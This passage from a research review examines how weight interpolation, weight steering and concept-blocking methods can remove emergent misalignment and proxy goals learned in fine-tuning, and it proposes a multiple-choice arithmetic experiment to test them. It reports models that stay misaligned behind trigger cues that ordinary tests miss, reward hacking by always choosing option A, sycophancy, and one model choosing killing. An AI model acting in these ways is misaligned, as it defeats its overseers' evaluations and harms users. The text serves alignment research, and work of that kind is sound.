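The comparison did not include weight interpolation, so we can only judge its performance across studies. On medical advice, the output penalty left 8% of the broad misalignment and 69% of the narrow behaviour, while Zhou and Rodolà's medical mixture at α = 0.6 left 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow behaviour. On legal and security advice, though, the penalty left only about 40% of the narrow behaviour, so it has no clear advantage over interpolation. Interleaving selected examples does seem to work better than interpolation, since it left less than 8% of the broad misalignment and at least 95% of the narrow behaviour in all four domains. The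 two studies used different models, data and judges, but the gap between interleaving and interpolation is large.

The linear example suggests why interleaving ordinary examples works. These examples add a second requirement, that training not change the model's behaviour on other prompts, and only the medical-only change meets both. Training then has to make this larger change, so a method that confines the fault to medical prompts could leave the model further from its original.

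### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Harmless data added to fine-tuning constrain the model only on prompts that resemble them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the usual general questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, misaligned answers to the same questions rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

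Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code left the same weakness, and so did inoculation prompting. Prompts that looked like the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Kaczér and colleagues' methods may therefore have prevented less misalignment than their low rates on general questions suggest.

Quick recoveries can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in response length between the datasets. When they equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

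A proxy goal could likewise survive wherever the context resembles the narrow task. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that their interventions often lowered misalignment both with and without the cue.

### Subtracting a direction after training

Suppose trainers know what fault they are looking for. They can then try to remove that part of the weight change and leave the rest. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a 2026 conference paper, does this with two extra fine-tuning runs, one that teaches the unwanted behaviour and one that teaches its opposite. If these give weights θ₊ and θ₋, the edited model is

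$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-k\,(\theta_{+}-\theta_{-})$$

where k sets the strength of the correction. Changes that both runs make, such as adapting to the format of the examples, cancel in the subtraction.

This method, called contrastive weight steering, partly reversed sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and excessive readiness to answer harmful requests in models that had developed these behaviours after fine-tuning on a task. It kept the gains on the task and often generalized further than adding a direction to the model's activations.

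One of the experiments comes close to testing a proxy goal. The model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user suggested an answer that was always right, so agreeing with the user scored as well as doing the calculation. The test used suggestions that were always wrong. Weight steering countered the resulting sycophancy better than activation steering did, but building the correction required examples of sycophancy and its opposite, which meant knowing what the proxy was.

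Subtraction after training can also remove some of the skill. In the linear example, removing u from the shortest change leaves v at 2. The push on other prompts falls to zero, but the push on medical prompts falls from 10 to 2, below the required 6. If trainers block u from the start, training can compensate by raising v to 10.

### Blocking a direction during training

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* takes this second approach. The researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then remove the activations' components along those directions throughout fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, this reduced misaligned responses by a factor of ten without reducing performance on the training task.

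The researchers also tested the method on tasks in which a misleading cue matched the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matched gender stereotypes about professions. On tests that reversed the cue, blocking the relevant concepts raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The method failed on a task where the cue and the correct rule were both about grammar and the researchers couldn't find separate directions for them. The method doesn't need examples of the failure, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept.

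Nadaf's experiment used the same kind of blocking and eliminated the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment. In the linear example, that would happen if there were no v to use instead. This evidence is weak, though, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment scores as the broad misalignment, so anything that made all the answers better aligned would have lowered both.

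The timing of the block mattered a great deal. Blocking the persona directions only when the finished model generated answers removed just 36% of the broad misalignment. Nadaf also edited a finished model's weights to clear the persona directions. Adding the persona back to the activations then produced misalignment at the same dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the space the edit had cleared.

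Training compensates for whatever trainers do to the activations, so steering them in the seemingly safe direction can make the finished model less aligned. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a bad persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition. The result still fits the logic of preventive steering, which pushes towards the bad persona during training and leaves the finished model better aligned.

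### Misalignment can find another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of removing them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From these they selected 20 features that passed two tests: changing the feature one way made the original model misaligned, and changing it the other way made a misaligned model better. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

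$$\max\!\big(0,\;z-z_{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its value in the original model, and features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image. The model can therefore move as far as it likes in other respects.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified the features using only bad financial advice, but penalising them reduced emergent misalignment in all six domains tested. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while the narrow behaviour fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Higher strengths reduced misalignment by up to about 95%. The method gave a better trade-off than an output penalty, preventive steering, inoculation prompting and steering at test time. The comparison again omitted weight interpolation.

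These results come from one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. When the researchers replaced that layer's activations with the original model's as the fine-tuned model generated each answer, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal causing it was already present at that layer, in features the penalty had missed. A new search found more such features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

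According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning updates can start at right angles to the directions on which safety depends, but the curvature of the training loss may bend later updates into those directions.

Interpolation has an advantage here because it happens after training, when the model can no longer learn to circumvent it, and because it shrinks every change, including changes in features that nobody has identified.

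### Is there a safe direction to move in?

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a safe direction rather than harmful ones. They subtract an unaligned base model's weights from those of its aligned version and call the result the alignment direction. They then measure how far they can move three aligned models' weights in different directions before safety breaks down.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along a harmful direction |
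|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The models stayed safe under weight changes 13 to 67 times as long along the alignment direction as in other directions. Yang and colleagues call this pattern a "narrow safety basin". The length of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces safety.

The AsFT training method penalises the part of each weight change that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. Researchers tested it by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news stories, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in. The model gave harmful answers to an average of 4.1% of malicious requests, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It classified stories about as accurately as the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

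The direction may not explain this success. Harmful weight changes were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction (cosine about 0.0006), so penalising all perpendicular movement may be close to penalising the whole change. Penalising only movement along the alignment direction had no benefit, but that could be because there was so little of it. Of the methods Yang and colleagues compared with AsFT, Lisa was the nearest to a plain limit on distance. It restricts how far the weights drift, and it left 14.5% of answers harmful. That result favours AsFT, but Lisa also differs from it in other ways. Yang and colleagues did not compare AsFT with interpolation.

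Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that the alignment direction is specific to safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the strongest directions of the original alignment training. This made the mathematics models better at mathematics, and the harmful models more harmful, than keeping an equal amount in random directions did. When they trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed those directions from the result, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

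Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that constraints of this kind regulate "the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature". This finding and AsFT's could both be correct, because Ponkshe and colleagues edited finished models, whereas AsFT acts during training, when the model can still learn the task another way. But if the same directions amplify both good and bad behaviour, whether moving along the alignment direction is safe depends on what the model is learning.

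### What a single α can and cannot separate

Lowering a single α shrinks both the skill and the proxy, so it can separate them only if the proxy stops controlling behaviour before the skill is lost. Methods that act on a direction can treat the skill and the proxy differently if the two lie in different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that safety and general learning are at least partly entangled, which would limit these methods.

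Targeted methods also need examples of the proxy or a recognisable concept behind it. Interpolation needs neither, so it remains an option against proxies nobody has found.

Trainers could also combine the two approaches by restraining fine-tuning against the faults they know about, then interpolating with the original model in case there are others. The closeness account suggests that the mixture's behaviour would then be harder to predict from the two models being averaged. In the linear example, the medical-only change is 2.2 times as long as the shortest one, so for the same curvature, the gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs would be five times as large. Scaling down the weight changes of models trained with interleaved data or with BLOCK-EM would test this prediction.

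## How could one tell that a goal, and not only a behaviour, was kept?

A weight-averaged model can follow a proxy less often than the fine-tuned model without having regained the intended goal. It may have become worse at pursuing any goal, become incoherent, or not consistently favour either goal. For example, a CoinRun agent may stop running past the coin because it falls into the first pit, rather than because it is seeking the coin.

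Greater competence can also be mistaken for evidence that a goal was kept. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one for the consequences of its actions and one for the reward. Predicting consequences better normally helps the agent in unfamiliar situations, but if the reward model assigns high reward to the wrong outcome, it also helps the agent bring about that outcome. Averaging could likewise make a model better at pursuing a proxy goal if it improved general competence, as it did for CLIP, but left the proxy in place.

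### Situations that separate the goals

To find out which goal a model has, researchers need situations in which the two goals call for different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define these situations formally. They call each complete configuration of an environment, such as one maze layout, a level. Let V_R(π, ℓ) be the average return that policy π earns in level ℓ when scored by the intended goal R, and let R̃ be the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

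$$\arg\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde R}(\pi,\ell)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V_{R}(\pi,\ell)$$

Training on such a level gives no signal against pursuing the proxy well. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C:

$$V_R(\tilde\pi,\ell)<\max_{\pi}V_R(\pi,\ell)-C\quad\text{for some }\tilde\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}V_{\tilde R}(\pi,\ell)$$

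A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from q_train in training to q_deploy in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when q_train is close to 0 and q_deploy is close to 1, so that the goals rarely conflict in training but usually do in deployment.

A test of goals needs a stricter condition than this. In one of their environments, a mouse is meant to find cheese but may learn to go to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. Suppose a level has two equally short routes to the corner, and only one passes the cheese. The level counts as distinguishing because a corner-seeking mouse could miss the cheese, but it might still find it by luck. In a good test level, every policy that is best for either the proxy or the intended goal does badly on the other.

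Scoring the agent by both goals, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, then distinguishes most of the possibilities. A high score on only one goal suggests that the agent is pursuing that goal, and low scores on both suggest that it has lost competence. Middling scores on both are ambiguous, because the agent could be undecided in every level or pursuing different goals in different levels.

Mapping the agent's return by cheese position can help with the ambiguous case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze's walls and starting point fixed, placed the cheese in 122 different positions, and recorded the agent's return for each. Agents trained with better methods, or on more distinguishing levels, reached the cheese in more of the positions. Drawing this map at each α would show whether a mixture finds cheese throughout the maze or only near the route to the corner.

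Testers also have to decide what counts as failure. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the original definition of goal misgeneralization requires that a goal-directed policy explain the agent's behaviour better than one without goal-directedness, and that the agent earn a low intended reward. The definition gives no formal threshold for "low", so researchers should set one before they see the results.

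Some conflicts are hard to construct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal in training. They differ only on cases the engineer would get wrong, so testers need another way to know the right answers to those cases.

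### What a single score can hide

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn as much by always choosing A as by solving the problems. In the test, the correct answer could be in any of the four positions.

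Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%. When trained with shuffled answers instead, it chose A 33% of the time and scored 67%. Some larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut of choosing A.

Neither number is enough alone. An accuracy of 26% is about what random guessing would give. If averaging with the original model lowered the share of A answers to 25%, the averaged model could be solving the problems or guessing. Questions whose correct answer is not A distinguish these cases, especially if researchers also check the model's written working. The table gives idealised results for such questions.

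| What the model does | Chooses the correct option | Chooses A | Correct number in its working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and chooses accordingly | nearly always | almost never | nearly always |
| Can solve the problem but chooses A | almost never | nearly always | often |
| Wavers between the correct option and A | about half the time | about half the time | often |
| Cannot solve the problem and guesses | about 25% | about 25% | seldom |

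Some of the trained models could still do the mathematics. One correctly calculated a $2 difference in price between two juice boxes, which was option D, but then chose A. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to judge the working and found that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option on 66% of questions. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that compared only the final number in the working with the right answer, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

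Changing the order of the options can also reveal that a model is following a proxy. In one test, models had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After training on the shortcut, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. A tester who only listed killing as option A might have concluded that the model was disposed to violence. The test used one prompt, and most of the larger models rarely chose killing in either order.

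Surface properties of the training data can mislead testers in a similar way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the safe financial advice was much longer than the risky advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from a second round of training on risky advice, but that protection disappeared once the answer lengths matched.

The same confusion can arise with mixtures. If fine-tuning teaches short answers and the original model writes long ones, lowering α also changes the length of the answers. A fair comparison needs a control model that is fine-tuned on examples of the same length and format but without the proxy, then mixed at the same values of α. If the same change appears in both sets of mixtures, it isn't evidence that averaging diluted the proxy.

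Incoherent answers can also make a model look better aligned, because they did not count as misaligned in that study or in Zhou and Rodolà's. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 30% of the time, and mixing makes 40% of all its answers incoherent but leaves its disposition unchanged in the rest. The misalignment rate over all answers then falls to 18%. The rates also came from only eight questions, with 50 answers to each, so a change on a single question could move the total by up to 12.5 percentage points.

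### Has anyone tested a proxy this way?

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no study that trains a model towards a known proxy goal, interpolates its weights with those of the original model, and measures which goal the resulting model pursues.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava came closest in *Fuse to Forget* (2023). They fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted shortcuts in a small part of the training data, where special tokens inserted into the review determined the label. For example, one shortcut depended on which of two tokens came first, and another on which appeared more often.

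Averaging two models with different shortcuts kept their accuracy on ordinary reviews, but both shortcuts had faded by about the midpoint between the two models' weights. When the two models also shared a shortcut, the average kept it with only a small drop in accuracy. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, lost almost all of the shortcuts and was more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models.

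These results support the prediction that averaging weakens unshared shortcuts and preserves shared ones. They don't test averaging back toward an original model, because every parent model with a shortcut was averaged with another fine-tuned model or, in one case, with random weights. The planted labels also matched the shortcut even when it contradicted the review, whereas a proxy goal agrees with the intended goal throughout training.

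Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained Gemma language models on human preferences by reinforcement learning, then moved their weights part of the way back towards the starting point. At a given α, the mixtures kept more than a share α of the gain in reward, with less than a share α of the KL divergence from the starting point. This is a good trade-off, but as in the alignment-tax experiments, a high reward doesn't show which goal the mixtures pursued.

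*UMM-RM* (2025) compares the reward used in training with scores from a separate "gold" reward model, which distinguishes a proxy from something closer to the intended goal. However, it averages parts of the reward model rather than the policy trained with it. *Rewarded soups* (2023) interpolates between policies trained on different rewards. The researchers knew both aims, but neither was a proxy hidden behind the other during training.

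### A direct experiment

Multiple-choice arithmetic would make an inexpensive test. The intended goal is to choose the correct option wherever it appears, and the proxy is to choose A. Researchers would first train a model on ordinary arithmetic with shuffled answers, then check that it finds the correct option in every position and across several formats. This would give them an original model that demonstrably has the intended goal, at least for questions of this kind.

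They would then fine-tune the model on something it can't yet do, such as multiple-choice arithmetic in which the operators have swapped meanings and the correct option is always A. The training examples should include worked solutions, because if training rewarded only the final letter, the model could learn to choose A without learning the new arithmetic.

Conflict cases are questions in the new arithmetic with the correct answer at B, C or D. To measure the skill separately, researchers can ask for the answer without giving options, so that the proxy can't affect it. They should confirm that the fine-tuned model has learned both the skill and the proxy, because if it hasn't learned the proxy, the test can't show whether averaging removes it.

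The fine-tuning data should contain no cases where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Even a few could teach the model the intended goal, and the result could then be mistakenly attributed to weight averaging. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three environments, ordinary training no longer misgeneralized once about 1% of levels distinguished the goals, though the other two required about 10%.

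Choosing A takes no competence, so one could object that this proxy is a habit, not a goal. A harder version could adapt a task from *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, in which a model is given more than one multiple-choice question and must answer the intended one. If two questions had the same correct letter throughout training but different ones in the test, a model that correctly answered the wrong question would be competently pursuing the wrong aim. The cheese mazes would extend the test to agents that act over many steps.

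For each fine-tuned model, researchers would vary α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with smaller steps wherever behaviour changes quickly. At each step they would measure the model's new skill, its choices in conflict cases, and its general competence, including coherence and accuracy on unrelated tasks. They should record the final choice and the probabilities of both A and the correct option.

Several kinds of conflict case are necessary, and researchers should hold some back until they have chosen α. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows why one test is not enough. A team of AI agents looked for defences against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. Their method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark they had optimised for, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a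 third, where it made results worse. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when they trained shortcut-trained models for 200 more steps on shuffled mathematics questions. Some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects.

The whole procedure needs to be repeated with different seeds, counting each run as one data point. Ten runs would be a reasonable start. If all ten learned the proxy, the 5% calculation used for the misalignment seeds would imply that at least 74% of all such runs learn it.

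### Comparing methods at equal skill

Comparing weight averaging with three other methods would help show whether any benefit comes from the averaging itself. One is an output ensemble of the original and fine-tuned models. Another is early stopping, which tests whether averaging has any advantage over training less. The third is a divergence penalty like the one Kaczér and colleagues tested.

Researchers should compare all of these at the same level of new skill, because any method can reduce proxy behaviour by making the model learn less. *ODIN* (2024) reports a trade-off of this kind in language models that learned to write excessively long answers because the reward model favoured them. A stronger divergence penalty limited the length but also lowered the models' win score against other answers.

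In a reinforcement-learning version of the experiment, theory makes a specific prediction about the penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that for a prompt x, an answer y with reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the original model. Suppose the original is nine times as likely to work out that the answer is A as to choose A without working. The penalised model should keep that nine-to-one ratio at any penalty strength.

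The proof treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning on one question can change its behaviour on another. The result also covers only prompts in training, so the experiment has to measure what the model does in conflict cases.

### What the three accounts predict

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a good reason to write down predictions for this experiment before running it. Researchers could plant one proxy or several, for example by also making the correct option the longest or including a particular phrase in it. They could then average models that learned the same proxies or different ones, and vary the number of runs and the amount of fine-tuning.

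| What varies | Feature diversity | Variance between runs | Closeness of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy or many | Averaging helps more with many, if they favour different wrong answers | Matters only if it changes how much the runs disagree | No direct prediction |
| Shared or unshared proxies | Unshared proxies weaken and shared ones persist | Unshared errors shrink and shared ones remain as bias | Models with different proxies may have a loss barrier between them |
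| Few or many runs | More runs help if they bring different proxies | Random error falls in proportion to 1/M, but shared bias remains | More runs help only if their weights are close enough to average |
| Small or large weight change | If a larger change makes the model over-confident, a smaller α is necessary | Only the locality error should grow | The gap between the mixture and an output ensemble grows with the square of the change |

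Most of these predictions concern averages of several fine-tuned models. The arithmetic of margins gives a more exact prediction for interpolation with the original model. With conflict cases, researchers can measure b and s, the two models' preferences for the intended and proxy actions, along with m and g, their preferences for the unskilled and skilled answers. Before making any mixtures, they can use these four values to predict which values of α should keep both the skill and the goal. The measured range should match the prediction if the weights are close enough for scores to mix linearly.

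The feature-diversity account would be doubtful if averaging weakened a proxy shared by every model as much as it weakened unshared ones. The variance account would fail if runs that had all learned the same proxy with similar strength averaged to a model with the intended goal, or if adding independent runs left their random errors unchanged. A large difference between mixtures and output ensembles after very small weight changes would be evidence against the closeness account, unless the scores curved unusually sharply in the direction of the change. Agreement after a large change wouldn't refute that account, because the scores might hardly curve in that direction.

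The proposal would fail for this model and proxy if every mixture with the new skill still chose A in conflict cases, or if mixtures stopped choosing A only as they lost the ability to do the arithmetic. It would also fail if the selected mixture chose correctly on the conflict cases used to select α but went back to A on held-out cases. If early stopping protected the goal equally well at the same level of skill, interpolation might still be convenient, but there would be little reason to credit averaging with protecting the goal.
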